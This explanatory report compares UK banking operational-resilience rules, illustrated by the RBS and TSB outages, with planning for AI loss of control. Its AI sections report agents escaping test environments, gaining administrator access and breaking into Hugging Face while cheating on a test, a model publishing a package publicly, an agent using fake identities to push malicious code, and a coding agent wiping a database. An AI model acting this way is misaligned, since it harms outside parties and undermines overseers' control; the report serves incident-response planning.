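# Applying financial operational resilience rules to planning for AI loss of control

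## What are operational resilience and AI loss of control?

In financial regulation, operational resilience is how well a bank, an insurer or a whole financial system copes with disruptions such as a failed software update or a supplier that stops working. In AI safety, loss of control refers to situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Banks already work under detailed resilience rules, but planning for loss of control is much newer. When *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) surveyed the field, the most relevant work was less than a year old. If the two problems are similar enough, companies that build advanced AI might save effort by adapting rules used in banking.

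### Operational resilience

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, defines operational resilience as the ability to "prevent, adapt to, respond to, recover from, and learn from operational disruptions". Every verb except "prevent" describes what a firm does once a disruption has begun. The PRA explicitly assumes that disruptions will, from time to time, leave firms temporarily unable to provide their services.

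Suppose a bank causes a payments outage by installing a faulty update on the last Friday of the month, when many employers pay wages. Its customers can no longer send money from their phones. Better testing might have prevented this. The bank adapts by taking urgent payments through branches and call centres. It responds by tracing the fault and telling customers what is happening, and it recovers by restoring the old software and clearing the backlog. Afterwards it changes how it releases updates.

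The PRA's rules focus on services, such as making payments, rather than the servers or apps behind them. An important business service is one the firm provides to outside users and whose disruption could threaten the firm or the financial system. Payroll does not qualify because it serves people inside the bank, but a bank must still look after any internal step that an outside service depends on. For each important business service, the bank sets an impact tolerance, which is the maximum tolerable disruption and always includes a length of time.

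### What a frontier AI lab runs, and what it can switch off

A frontier AI lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. The core of each model is its weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces. Weights are stored as computer files, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. Everyone else has to use it through someone who has a copy.

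Most customers send their requests to the lab, and the model answers from computers that the lab owns or rents. Increasingly, the model works as an agent. Software around the model lets it use tools to run code, browse the web or send messages, then returns the results so that the model can choose the next step. How much harm an agent can do depends heavily on what people connect it to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, emphasises the systems an agent interacts with, the channels through which it can act, and the actions people have authorised it to take. For example, an agent with access to cloud computing could create new servers for itself, which a customer service chatbot could not do.

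Labs also use their own models internally, including some that they never release. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, examines this internal use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A deployed model is one in use by customers or by the lab's staff. A model under training or test is not deployed, but it may still have tools and a route to the outside world. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI had no plans to release.

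A lab can cut off customers' access to a model, end its own staff's use of it, and stop a training or test run. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company stopped test runs, quarantined the prototype's weights and delayed its most advanced training runs. These measures work only while the lab controls the computers that hold the weights. That assumption is weaker than it used to be, because the agents in the same incident gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

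A lab cannot control other people's copies of a model once its weights have been openly released or stolen. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* recounts how Hugging Face investigated the break-in with GLM-5.2, a model whose Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, publishes the weights. Hugging Face ran its copy on its own machines, which kept the attackers' data in-house but also means that Zhipu AI cannot switch that copy off. If the model turned out to have a dangerous fault, Zhipu AI could do little more than publish a warning and a better version. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) for the research organisation RAND, points out that users can also modify open models with little oversight.

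Shutting down a model does not undo what it has already done. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) describes a hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, was supposed to have no internet connection. It did have one, and it published a software package on a real public repository. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on fifteen systems whose owners had nothing to do with the exercise.

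### Defining loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "AI loss of control" only for scenarios in which nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". The system must be capable of undermining human control, it must tend to use that capability, and people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity to do so. The definition deliberately excludes today's misbehaving chatbots and agents. The report also sets aside "passive" loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions to AI that they gradually lose control.

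RAND's definition, from Somani and colleagues, is broader than the Safety Report's because it does not require that control be hard to regain. It covers any case in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. For example, if an agent wrecked a power grid in an hour and engineers then shut it down easily, the incident would fit RAND's definition but not the Safety Report's.

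Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works, found no agreed meaning of AI loss of control, and proposed three degrees of it instead. A Deviation causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as with human extinction. They set the line between Deviation and Bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a figure they adapted from a US government assessment of national-level threats.

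The degrees are more useful as vocabulary than as measurements. Only 12 of the 40 loss-of-control scenarios the team found were concrete enough for it to estimate a cost. The team used that estimate for both severity (how many people a scenario harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt), so both dimensions of its chart show the same thing. Anyone planning a response particularly needs to know about persistence, and cost is a poor stand-in for it because a fault can cost billions and still be easy to stop.

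The definition of loss of control matters because laws and codes rely on it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues note that this arguably already covers a model that cheats on a test. The Safety Report's narrow definition works better for a comparison with banking because it separates incidents that people can end from those they may not be able to end.

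### From misbehaviour to loss of control

AI incidents are easiest to compare with bank failures if they sit on a single scale, ordered by how hard they are to stop.

| Position on the scale | Example | Can people stop it? | Fit with banking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary misbehaviour | A coding agent wipes a company's database after its user told it to change nothing | Yes, easily | Resembles the routine faults that a bank fixes every week |
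| Contained incident | OpenAI's test agents break into Hugging Face | Yes, once somebody notices | Closest fit: serious and disruptive, but recoverable |
| Full loss of control | None so far | Only at extreme cost, or never | Poor fit: bank rules assume that recovery is possible |

The fit in the last column is by analogy, because the PRA wrote its rules for banks and insurers and does not propose them for AI labs.

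People disagree about how alarming the July incident in the middle row is. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". When Scientific American asked Alan Woodward, an expert, in effect whether this was AI running amok, he said no. The two views are compatible, because the agents were trying to cheat on a test and showed no wider aim, but nobody had authorised them to break into another company, and OpenAI took days to notice.

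*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, provides a finer scale. It runs from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, where control mechanisms have broken down and harm is spreading widely. It also marks a threshold above which nobody can return a system to a safe state without destructive measures. In August 2026 the think tank placed the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents at Level 2. It also placed a third case there, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which an agent created fake online identities to push malicious code into a public software project.

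Level 2 looks lenient for the fake-identities case, given the scale's wording. Level 3 can apply when two or more warning behaviours occur together in one system, and the institute counted three: deception, manipulation and unauthorised acquisition of resources. The levels are better read as a rough ordering than as a measurement.

The gap between a contained incident and full loss of control has probably narrowed during 2026. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that AI agents could not yet sustain the long autonomous operation that loss of control would require. By July, agents had spent more than four days moving through Hugging Face's systems, taking roughly 17,600 separate actions. METR studied an intermediate step it calls a rogue deployment, in which agents run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents inside the four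 labs in February and March could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it highly robust against attempts to shut it down. METR expected that robustness to grow substantially within months. The labs could redact non-public information or leave the exercise silently, which limits the evidence, but METR had unusually direct access to their internal models.

### The stages of a response

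The standard steps in incident response are, in order, detection, verification, containment, removal of the cause, and recovery. Gruetzemacher adapts them from a guide to computer security incidents by NIST, the US standards agency. The July incident illustrates most of these steps.

Detection is noticing that something is wrong. On 19 July a security alert at OpenAI flagged suspicious activity. Verification is working out what caused the alert, since the same alert could come from a human attacker, a software fault or an AI agent. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, staff concluded on 20 July that their own agents were probably behind the Hugging Face break-in. Containment is stopping the system from acting further. OpenAI took its first containment measures also on 20 July and told the public on 21 July.

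Removing the cause is a separate task, and skipping it is dangerous. Two weeks earlier, agents had overloaded an internal service that supplied software packages to the test environment. OpenAI's security team blocked the route the agents had used, removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests. These repairs did not change the model's tendency to look for ways out, and by 8 July the agents had found another.

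A bank can usually trace an outage to something it can replace, such as a bad update or a broken supplier link. When a model misbehaves, part of the cause may lie in its training. OpenAI found that one of the prototype's training runs had reinforced complex forms of cheating, which may have made the later behaviour more likely. Fixing such a fault means retraining the model, retiring it, or rolling back to an earlier version, which helps only if that version lacks the fault. Gruetzemacher raises the worse possibility that a system working against its operators could leave dormant copies on other machines, to restart once containment ends.

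The last step is recovery, which means restoring normal service and repairing the damage, including damage to outsiders. The PRA's definition also covers preventing incidents and learning from them.

### Why compare the two, and where they part

The comparison is attractive because both fields have to plan for failures that they cannot fully prevent. The PRA starts from that premise, and AI safety has been moving towards it, partly because of the evidence. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarises the report as finding that no combination of current methods eliminates failures entirely, and that agents leave people less time to step in before a failure does harm. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported after the July incident that labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside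 their test environments. Yet Gruetzemacher found that research on loss of control still concentrates almost entirely on prevention. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, which is the kind of question that banks have had to answer in writing.

The most important difference is that a bank in trouble tries to keep a service running, while a lab in trouble may need to stop one. The PRA accepts that continuing a service can sometimes do more harm than suspending it, for instance when a bank can no longer trust its data. But suspension is the exception for a bank, whereas it may well be a lab's first response to a misbehaving model.

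The Hugging Face break-in barely counted as an outage for OpenAI, because its products stayed available throughout and its customers lost nothing. If the model responsible had been one that millions of people use at work, OpenAI would have had to take it away from them to contain it, causing the kind of disruption that operational resilience rules for banks exist to limit.

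## Why did banking regulators stop relying on backup recovery plans?

Before the recent rules limiting such disruption, banks prepared for trouble mainly by planning how to get their computers running again. Regulators still expect banks to have those plans, but two large British failures showed that the plans helped little when the trouble came from software or a supplier.

### Backup sites and recovery targets

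Business continuity planning prepares an organisation to keep working, at a level it has chosen in advance, when something goes wrong. The part that deals with computers is usually called disaster recovery. A bank works out how long it could manage without each of its systems. It then sets a recovery time objective for each one, which is a target time for restoring it after a failure, and pays for enough backup to meet that target. A payments system that must return within minutes needs a second data centre with an up-to-date copy of everything, while an archive that can wait a few days may need only a nightly backup. Staff rehearse by switching over to the second site.

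This works well against fires, floods and power cuts, which knock out one building and leave the copy intact somewhere else.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 showed that a disaster could also close a whole district and keep staff away from it. The *Interagency Paper on Sound Practices* (2003), issued by the US central bank (the Federal Reserve), the supervisor of national banks (the OCC) and the securities regulator (the SEC), asked all financial firms to plan for both. It set stricter standards for clearing and settlement, which complete trades by moving the money and securities. The core organisations in those markets were to recover on the same business day, and ideally within two hours, according to the Civic Research Institute's *Money Laundering, Terrorism & Financial Institutions*.

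The US agencies already considered harm outside the firm. They aimed the standards at firms whose failure to settle by the end of the day could stop others from paying, and used a 5% share of a critical market as a rough threshold. But they left out retail banking, so the two-hour goal didn't help customers who couldn't access their wages.

They were also planning for events that damage power, transport or telecommunications across a region, or that force people to leave it, rather than for a software fault inside one bank. Many firms told the Federal Reserve, OCC and SEC that they could recover by the end of the day only with synchronous storage, which writes every transaction to both sites at once. This protects a bank against losing a building, but if a fault produces wrong balances at the first site, they are copied to the second almost immediately.

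### RBS in 2012

In June 2012, customers of Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), NatWest and Ulster Bank, all part of one group, could not make payments or see correct balances. The *Final Notice* (2014) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat their customers, explains what happened.

The fault lay in the batch scheduler, the software that puts each night's account updates in the right order. On Sunday 17 June, staff upgraded the scheduler that NatWest and Ulster Bank shared. On Monday night it ran slowly and some updates failed, so on Tuesday staff went back to the old version. They had tested the reversal, but with a different version of the upgrade. The version they had installed turned out to be incompatible with the old software. Many updates never appeared in the queue, and unprocessed ones piled up. By Thursday, Ulster Bank was more than a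 day behind, and files from different days were interfering with one another.

The upgrade had caused one bad night, and undoing it caused weeks of trouble. Rolling back a misbehaving AI model is a similar manoeuvre.

The outage affected at least 6.5 million customers, about a tenth of the UK population. Most systems at RBS and NatWest recovered by 26 June and most at Ulster Bank by 10 July. Cash machines generally stayed on, but they used out-of-date balances, so some people could not withdraw their money. Anyone checking only whether the machines were running would have seen little wrong. The outage also affected people who banked elsewhere, because payments they were counting on did not arrive. The group paid about £70.3 million in redress to its UK customers and £460,000 to non-customers.

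RBS had a continuity policy, but it covered only the total loss of a data centre. A second data centre would probably not have helped, since it would have needed the same scheduler and queues. An outside expert had reviewed an earlier version of the policy in 2011 and found it adequate and comparable with those of other banks, which suggests that the same gap was common in the industry. The Financial Conduct Authority also ruled out low spending and a poor emergency response as explanations, since the group was spending over £1 billion a year on maintaining its IT infrastructure and its technical staff handled the emergency satisfactorily.

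The FCA fined the three banks £42 million. The PRA added £14 million, its first fine, according to the Bank of England's *Prudential Regulation Authority fines Royal Bank of Scotland* (2014).

### TSB in 2018

TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers, ran on computer systems belonging to its former parent, Lloyds. Its new Spanish owner, Sabadell, wanted to move TSB to a version of its own platform. Sabadell's IT subsidiary, SABIS, built and operated the new system, relying on 85 other suppliers. TSB moved most of its operations to that system over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. The data transferred successfully, but the services failed almost at once.

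The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) reports that on the Monday, only about one in ten attempts to log in to internet banking succeeded. Attempted payments failed 48% of the time on the mobile app and 59% of the time in internet banking. Customers turned to the telephone, where those who got into the queue waited about 90 minutes and 70% gave up. Others went to branches, where the counter systems were failing too. The app, phones and branches all depended on the new platform, though a continuity planner might have treated phones and branches as the app's backup.

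The problems affected all of TSB's 550 branches and what the Bank of England called "a significant proportion" of its customers. The worst problems ended within days or weeks, but TSB did not return to normal until 10 December 2018, nearly eight months after the move. It received 225,492 complaints and paid £32.7 million in redress.

One outage on the first evening was deliberate. After about 40 customers reported that they could see other people's finances, TSB shut down all digital banking for seven hours while it found and fixed the cause. Measured against a recovery time objective, those hours are only lost time, even though the shutdown stopped a data breach. The shutdown was also the closest TSB came to containment in the sense that matters for an AI lab.

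The direct causes were errors in configuration, capacity and code. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) describes one that involved the backup arrangement. The new platform ran on two data centres at once, so that one could carry on if the other failed. TSB had planned to test them together, but a few weeks before the move it accepted a proposal from SABIS to test only one. Staff made that decision informally and neither documented nor escalated it. After the move, errors in how the two centres worked together broke customers' sessions on the app and the website.

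TSB could not go back to the Lloyds system, so it depended on SABIS to repair the new one. It had never directly assessed whether SABIS was ready to handle a serious incident. TSB's own response guides covered only the first 48 hours, and its rehearsals assumed that staff would fix any problem within a few days. TSB told the Financial Conduct Authority that it would not have gone ahead if it had thought an incident on this scale might occur. That is probably true, and it explains why its plans covered only the smaller failures it expected.

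The FCA fined TSB £29.75 million and the PRA fined it £18.9 million, for a total of £48.65 million. Without a discount for settling early, the total would have been £69.5 million. According to the Bank of England, the PRA later fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to supervise the outsourcing.

### The change in reasoning

UK regulators published a discussion paper on operational resilience in July 2018, while TSB was still recovering from its failed migration. Work on the paper had presumably begun before the migration, so TSB's failure cannot be its only origin, but the Prudential Regulation Authority says most of the policy was developed afterwards. Formal proposals followed in December 2019.

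The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Operational resilience* (2019) criticises many firms for not planning enough on the assumption that disruptions will occur. Conventional risk management weighs an event's severity by its likelihood, so a bank that judges a failure very unlikely can reasonably spend little on preparing for it. The paper proposes that firms instead assume the failure will happen and plan to keep the disruption within a limit, called the impact tolerance.

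The other change was that banks also had to consider harm to the public when setting their appetite for risk, which they normally base on their own commercial goals. The FCA's test is whether disruption would cause intolerable harm to clients or endanger the financial system. The PRA's test is partly about the bank itself, because a bank that collapses hurts everyone who relies on it.

Two of the detailed proposals would have applied to the earlier failures at RBS and TSB. Under the first, a service that keeps running on unreliable data is not within its limit, so RBS's cash machines would have been outside theirs. Under the second, a bank must be able to stay within its limits whether or not it uses outside suppliers, so TSB would have had to take responsibility for whether SABIS was ready.

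The regulators identified different weaknesses at different times. In 2014 the Financial Conduct Authority criticised RBS for planning too much around recovery and too little around building systems that withstand faults. By 2021 the PRA was saying that the industry had often concentrated on prevention and needed to think more about recovery. The two criticisms are compatible, because RBS had a recovery plan for one unlikely physical disaster but hardly any plan for a common kind of software failure. Planning that starts from the service avoids some of this problem, since customers need their payments to work whatever has broken.

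### What firms objected to

The regulators extended the comment deadline by six months, to October 2020, because of the Covid-19 pandemic, and published the final rules in March 2021. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) received 48 responses, according to its policy statement, *Operational resilience* (2021). Most supported the main ideas but raised many practical objections.

| Objection | Respondents | The PRA's answer |
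|---|---|---|
| The timetable for analysing and repairing weaknesses is too short | 28 | Kept the timetable, but accepted less sophisticated analysis and testing in the first year |
| Firms under both the PRA and the FCA would need two limits for one service | 25 | Kept both, but let firms set them at the same point |
| The phrase "severe but plausible" is unclear | 17 | Refused to define it or list scenarios; expected good practice to emerge |
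| Regulators might punish firms for events beyond their control, such as sophisticated cyberattacks | 7 | Firms must prepare in advance, but may decide during an event not to restore a service in time |
| Several services failing together is the greater danger | 7 | Kept separate limits, but told firms to consider related services when setting them |
| Firms will struggle to judge their own effect on financial stability | 5 | Limited that duty to the largest banks and insurers |

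The PRA made concessions on scope and wording but kept the time limits and deadlines. Two respondents warned that requiring a time limit for every service could turn the exercise into box-ticking. The PRA replied that firms could add other measures, such as the number of interrupted transactions, but that without a time limit they would not plan properly for continuity.

The Prudential Regulation Authority's answer on suppliers was less convincing. Five respondents said that large suppliers might be slow or unwilling to help, especially when the bank had little bargaining power. The regulator said that it would be proportionate, and that it might be enough for a bank to show that it had satisfied itself about a supplier's testing. TSB had satisfied itself about its supplier, SABIS, before the migration, but it had relied on a letter from SABIS that TSB's regulators later described as partly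 a statement of good intentions.

Six respondents asked for an anonymised library of real incidents, which would have helped firms judge what was plausible. The PRA made no changes in response, but said it would consider the idea in later work on incident reporting.

By 31 March 2022, when the rules took effect, firms had to identify their important business services and set an impact tolerance for each. They had until 31 March 2025 to make sure they could stay within those tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios. The Bank of England, PRA and FCA's *Operational resilience* (2021) reports a complaint that some repairs would take much longer than three years. The regulators kept the 2025 deadline and said the work would continue after it.

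### Binding and non-binding versions

Other authorities were moving in the same direction, but they did not all create binding limits.

In October 2020 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued guidance for the largest American banks, chiefly those with at least $250 billion in assets. The guidance brings together existing rules and advice and adds no new requirements. It uses the idea of a "tolerance for disruption", but each bank bases this tolerance on its own appetite for risk, and no rule requires the bank to stay within the tolerance.

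The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, through which central banks and supervisors agree common standards, published its principles for operational resilience in March 2021. The principles have no legal force until national authorities adopt them. The Bank of England, PRA and FCA helped to draft them and considered the August 2020 draft consistent with the UK approach, partly because both accept that some disruption will happen. However, the two differ on how much disruption a bank may tolerate. The Basel draft tied this to the bank's own risk appetite and capacity, so a bank might accept a long outage because it could withstand one. The UK rules also take into account whether other people could withstand it.

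The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a binding law, has applied since 17 January 2025. It covers banks, insurers and many other financial firms, but only for disruptions to information and communication technology. Firms have to analyse their impact tolerance for such disruptions and set recovery time objectives for each function. Unlike UK firms, they do not have to show that they can keep disruption to every important service within a limit based on harm to customers or the financial system. DORA also requires some firms to undergo simulated cyberattacks and places critical technology suppliers under direct oversight.

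DORA is more specific about backups than the UK rules. A firm that restores backup data on its own systems must use systems that are physically and logically separate from the source systems. This makes it harder for a fault or an intruder in the source systems to reach the backup.

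## How does an impact tolerance work, and has it made banks more resilient?

UK banks and insurers follow the operational resilience rules in five steps. They list their important business services, set an impact tolerance for each, map everything each service depends on, test whether they could stay within the tolerance, and fix whatever would stop them. The PRA's *SS1/21 Operational resilience* (2021), a supervisory statement, explains what the regulator expects at each step. The PRA leaves firms to set the limits themselves, such as how long a bank's payments may be down.

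### Choosing the services

The Prudential Regulation Authority wants each bank to keep a fairly short list of services. A bank decides whether a service belongs on the list by considering how a disruption would affect its profits, reputation and legal position. The largest banks also consider the effect on the wider economy. A bank has to know who uses the service to judge the harm, and it has to define the service narrowly enough to set a time limit on its disruption. "Mortgages" is too broad because it covers a collection of services and activities.

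A bank can also define a service too narrowly. In its 2021 policy statement, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) gave the example of cash machines. If a bank could provide cash another way, the important service is probably access to cash. The bank can then stay within its limit by sending customers to branch counters while engineers repair the machines. That works only if the counters keep running, which they did not at TSB. A bank also generally can't count on its competitors to step in, because the PRA wants it to consider the harm that would occur if nobody acted to reduce it.

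The rules cover a bank's internal processes only where a service to outside users depends on them. If a bank's risk department has to approve each trade, a failure in the approval process stops the trading service. The bank must therefore make that process resilient, but it doesn't have to do the same for the rest of the risk department.

### Setting the limit

To set a tolerance, a bank can imagine the service stopping for longer and longer periods until the damage is no longer bearable. In the Prudential Regulation Authority's example, a firm that expects a risk to financial stability once a service has been down for five days would set its tolerance within five days. The limit also has to hold at the busiest times.

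When a bank sets an impact tolerance, it must ignore what caused the disruption and how probable it was, because a customer who cannot pay the rent is harmed just as much if the cause was rare. Likelihood does matter in testing, because firms have to stay within their tolerances only in severe but plausible scenarios. The PRA accepts, for instance, that some firms could not stay within theirs without power or telecommunications. An AI lab that set a similar tolerance would not have to estimate how likely a model is to misbehave before deciding how long it could let a misbehaving model keep acting. That would help, since few people would trust the estimate.

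An impact tolerance also doesn't account for how often disruptions happen. It limits the harm from a single disruption, so a bank with an eight-hour limit could have a seven-hour outage every week and never exceed it. Supervisors would no doubt object, but they would have to rely on other rules. This gap is more serious for AI, where one fault can recur in thousands of separate conversations and do so little harm in each that it could be ignored.

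A time limit could clash with the PRA's view that suspending a service is sometimes better than running it on unreliable data. Suppose the limit is six hours, and the software works again after five and a half, but staff have not yet checked the balances. If the limit were a strict deadline, the bank would be under pressure to reopen and might pay out money that customers do not have. The PRA therefore says a tolerance should not force a firm into inappropriate action. The tolerance mainly guides planning and investment, and during an incident it is one consideration among several.

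This exception is sensible, but it makes the limit less strict than "maximum tolerable" suggests, because a bank that exceeds it can say it was being careful. An AI lab would need the exception even more, because without it, a lab that had promised to restore a popular model within a day might put the model back online before anyone understood why it had misbehaved.

### A payments service with two limits

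Suppose a bank will tolerate at most eight hours of disruption to its payments service or 600,000 failed payments, whichever comes first. These figures are illustrative, since the PRA prescribes none. Customers make 60,000 payments an hour on an ordinary day and 100,000 an hour on payday.

After a total failure, staff need an hour and a half to find the fault and half an hour to decide to switch to the backup. They then restore the ledger, the system that records every customer's balance. After that, they need another hour and a half to check the balances and half an hour to reopen the service. This adds four hours to the time it takes to restore the ledger.

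| | Ordinary day | Payday |
|---|---|---|
| Payments per hour | 60,000 | 100,000 |
| Time until 600,000 payments have failed | 10 hours | 6 hours |
| Time limit | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Limit that applies first | Time, at 8 hours | Volume, at 6 hours |
| Time for the other steps | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Time left to restore the ledger | 4 hours | 2 hours |

As a formula:

recovery time objective = min(time limit, volume limit ÷ payments per hour) − time for the other steps

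The bank has to plan for payday, so the ledger's recovery time objective is min(8, 600,000 ÷ 100,000) − 4, or two hours. A bank that planned only for ordinary days would choose four hours. Even if its engineers met that target in every rehearsal, a payday outage would still last eight hours and cause 800,000 payments to fail.

Working backwards from the service also helps the bank decide what to spend money on. If staff took four hours to find the fault instead of one and a half, the outage would last eight and a half hours even if they restored the ledger in two hours. Better monitoring would then be worth more than faster ledger recovery. A bank that set a target for each system separately could easily miss this.

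The time limit is still useful when a failure is partial. If half of all payments failed on payday, the bank would take twelve hours to reach 600,000 failed payments, so it would reach the eight-hour limit first. The Prudential Regulation Authority also suggests a combined limit, under which a service must not run below a certain percentage of its normal capacity for longer than a set time.

The bank can similarly derive a recovery point objective, which is the maximum amount of recent data it can tolerate losing, measured in time. If the backup were ten minutes out of date on payday, staff would have to reconstruct about 17,000 payments, which would use up part of the same six hours.

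### Why one service can have two limits

Many firms answer to both the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), and may need two tolerances for the same service because the regulators have different aims. The PRA gives the example of a custodian, a firm that looks after shares and bonds for others, whose customers are small and medium-sized asset managers and investment firms. After six hours of disruption, these customers have trouble settling their trades, which could harm them. After eight hours, the damage to the custodian's reputation threatens the firm itself. The custodian would therefore set a six-hour tolerance for the FCA, which is concerned with harm to customers, and an eight-hour tolerance for the PRA, which is concerned with the firm's soundness.

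In practice, the custodian invests enough to meet the six-hour limit, which is also enough to meet the longer one. It still has to show that it considered the PRA's aims and tested its arrangements with the PRA's limit in mind.

The limit for protecting financial stability can be longer still. According to the Bank of England, as reported in Regulation Tomorrow's *Treasury Committee letter to bank and building society CEOs* (2025), a one-off outage at a single firm does not necessarily threaten the financial system, though a failure at a systemically important firm, or at several firms at once, could.

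Setting two limits makes a firm work out who would be harmed and when, which is useful even if one investment satisfies both and the second limit seems redundant. A lab with a misbehaving model could do the same for its customers, the outsiders the model might harm, and itself, and would probably find that harm begins at a different time for each.

### Mapping and repairs

Once a firm has set its limits, it maps each service by identifying and documenting the people, processes, technology, facilities and information that the service needs. For the payments service, the map would include the engineers who can restore the ledger, the instructions they follow, the data centres and the balance records. The firm might find that the ledger and its backup rely on the same login system, or that only two people know how to switch between them.

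The map has to include outside suppliers, and the firm should also understand how much those suppliers rely on others. Since the firm remains responsible for staying within its tolerances, it may ask a supplier to provide its own map. The Prudential Regulation Authority does not require this in every case, particularly if the firm can get assurance more simply.

Firms update their maps at least once a year, and sooner after a significant change. A lab that released new models every few months would have to update its maps more often, because a new model can have abilities the old map did not account for.

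A firm can use its map to design scenario exercises that remove particular resources and test whether the service would recover in time. If it would not, the firm has to fix the weaknesses. The PRA expects it to give priority to those that pose the greatest risk, taking account of how short the tolerance is and how far the firm is from meeting it.

The PRA is unlikely to accept a complicated business model as an excuse for failing to stay within an impact tolerance, because it regards the complexity as a weakness that the firm should address. But it says rapid technological change may be a reason, since improvements take time. An AI lab could always give that reason, so a version of these rules for labs would probably have to leave it out.

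### Outages before and after March 2025

If the rules work, disruptions should become shorter, but not necessarily rarer. This is because tolerances don't cover how often disruptions happen, and the PRA wants firms' tests to focus on response and recovery rather than prevention. But most of the published figures give the number of incidents without saying how long they lasted.

The FCA requires banks to publish how many major incidents they have reported to it. The FCA's *BCOBS 7.6 Publication of information about major operational or security incidents* (2018) bases this number on the reports that banks must file under payments law. The BBC's *Barclays tops list of banks with most IT shutdowns* lists the figures for the year to June 2019, well before the resilience rules took effect. Flanagan's *What to do if your banking app goes down* gives counts for the first year after the March 2025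 deadline, taken from research by the consumer organisation Which?. These counts probably come from the same kind of report.

| Bank | Year to June 2019 (BBC) | April 2025 to March 2026 (Flanagan) |
|---|---|---|
| Lloyds Bank | 23 | 22 |
| Bank of Scotland and Halifax | 19, as a single entry | 20 each |
| Santander | 21 | More than 22; Santander and its Cahoot brand had the most |

These counts have barely changed. Barclays' count did fall, from 33 in the year to June 2019 to 16 in 2024, according to its *Information about our current account services*, but the fall came before the deadline.

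The counts are also erratic. Which?'s *UK banks suffer five IT shutdowns every week* reported 17 incidents at Barclays for the year to September 2019, so the bank's total almost halved when the twelve-month window moved by three months, while the total for all banks rose from 228 to 265. Some of that total is double counting, because a single fault can be counted once for each brand in a banking group. Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland belong to one group, so their 62 incidents in the year to March 2026 could be as few as 22 separate failures.

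The best figures on how long outages last come from the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which in February 2025 asked nine banks and building societies how often IT failures had stopped customers from using their services, and for how many hours. Cyprus Mail's *Britain's top banks clocked up 33 days worth of IT glitches* (2025) reports that they disclosed at least 158 incidents and 803 hours of disruption between January 2023 and February 2025, or about five hours per incident.

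The average length of an outage differed a good deal between banks. City AM's *Natwest, Barclays, HSBC lead months worth of online banking outages* gives 33 incidents and 93 hours for Barclays, against 32 incidents and 176 hours for HSBC. HSBC's outages therefore lasted about twice as long on average, a difference in resilience that the number of incidents alone doesn't show. According to ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, the banks most often blamed the outages on outside suppliers and planned changes to their systems, both of which were involved in TSB's 2018 failure.

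The 803 hours are a sum across nine institutions. Each lost about 89 hours on average out of the 18,288 in the 25-month period, so its services were available roughly 99.5% of the time. BCS, the professional body for computing, calculated 95.61% because it compared the combined total with the hours in the period without dividing it among the nine institutions.

The total also leaves out two large outages on or near payday, at Barclays in January 2025 and at Lloyds in February, as the BBC's *Banks to pay customers millions after month's worth of IT outages* reports. Barclays told MPs that its fault had limited some customers' ability to log in and make payments at different times during the day. A bank could reasonably record that as one long outage or several short ones, so even the recorded hours of outage depend on judgement.

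Flanagan's figures for the year after the deadline do not include hours, so they cannot show whether outages have become shorter. Santander's *Our performance and availability* suggests that many may be short or partial. It lists the bank's online and mobile services as available approximately 100% of the time from April to June 2026, just after a year in which Santander and Cahoot had the most incidents. But the periods do not overlap, so Santander may have had a good quarter.

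Large outages have continued. Lloyds customers had difficulty logging in on 12 March 2026, and the FCA responded the same day by saying that resilience must be a priority for retail banks, according to MLex's *UK FCA stresses operational-resilience expectations as Lloyds suffers IT glitch* (2026). On 27 July, customers of several banks reported trouble with transfers and payments, according to PYMNTS's *UK Banking Customers Face Transfer and Payment Glitches* (2026). Three weeks later, another fault locked thousands of Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland customers out of their accounts, according to IBTimes UK's *Lloyds Banking App Outage Frustrates UK Customers* (2026). These outages don't prove that the rules have failed, because each bank may have recovered within its tolerance.

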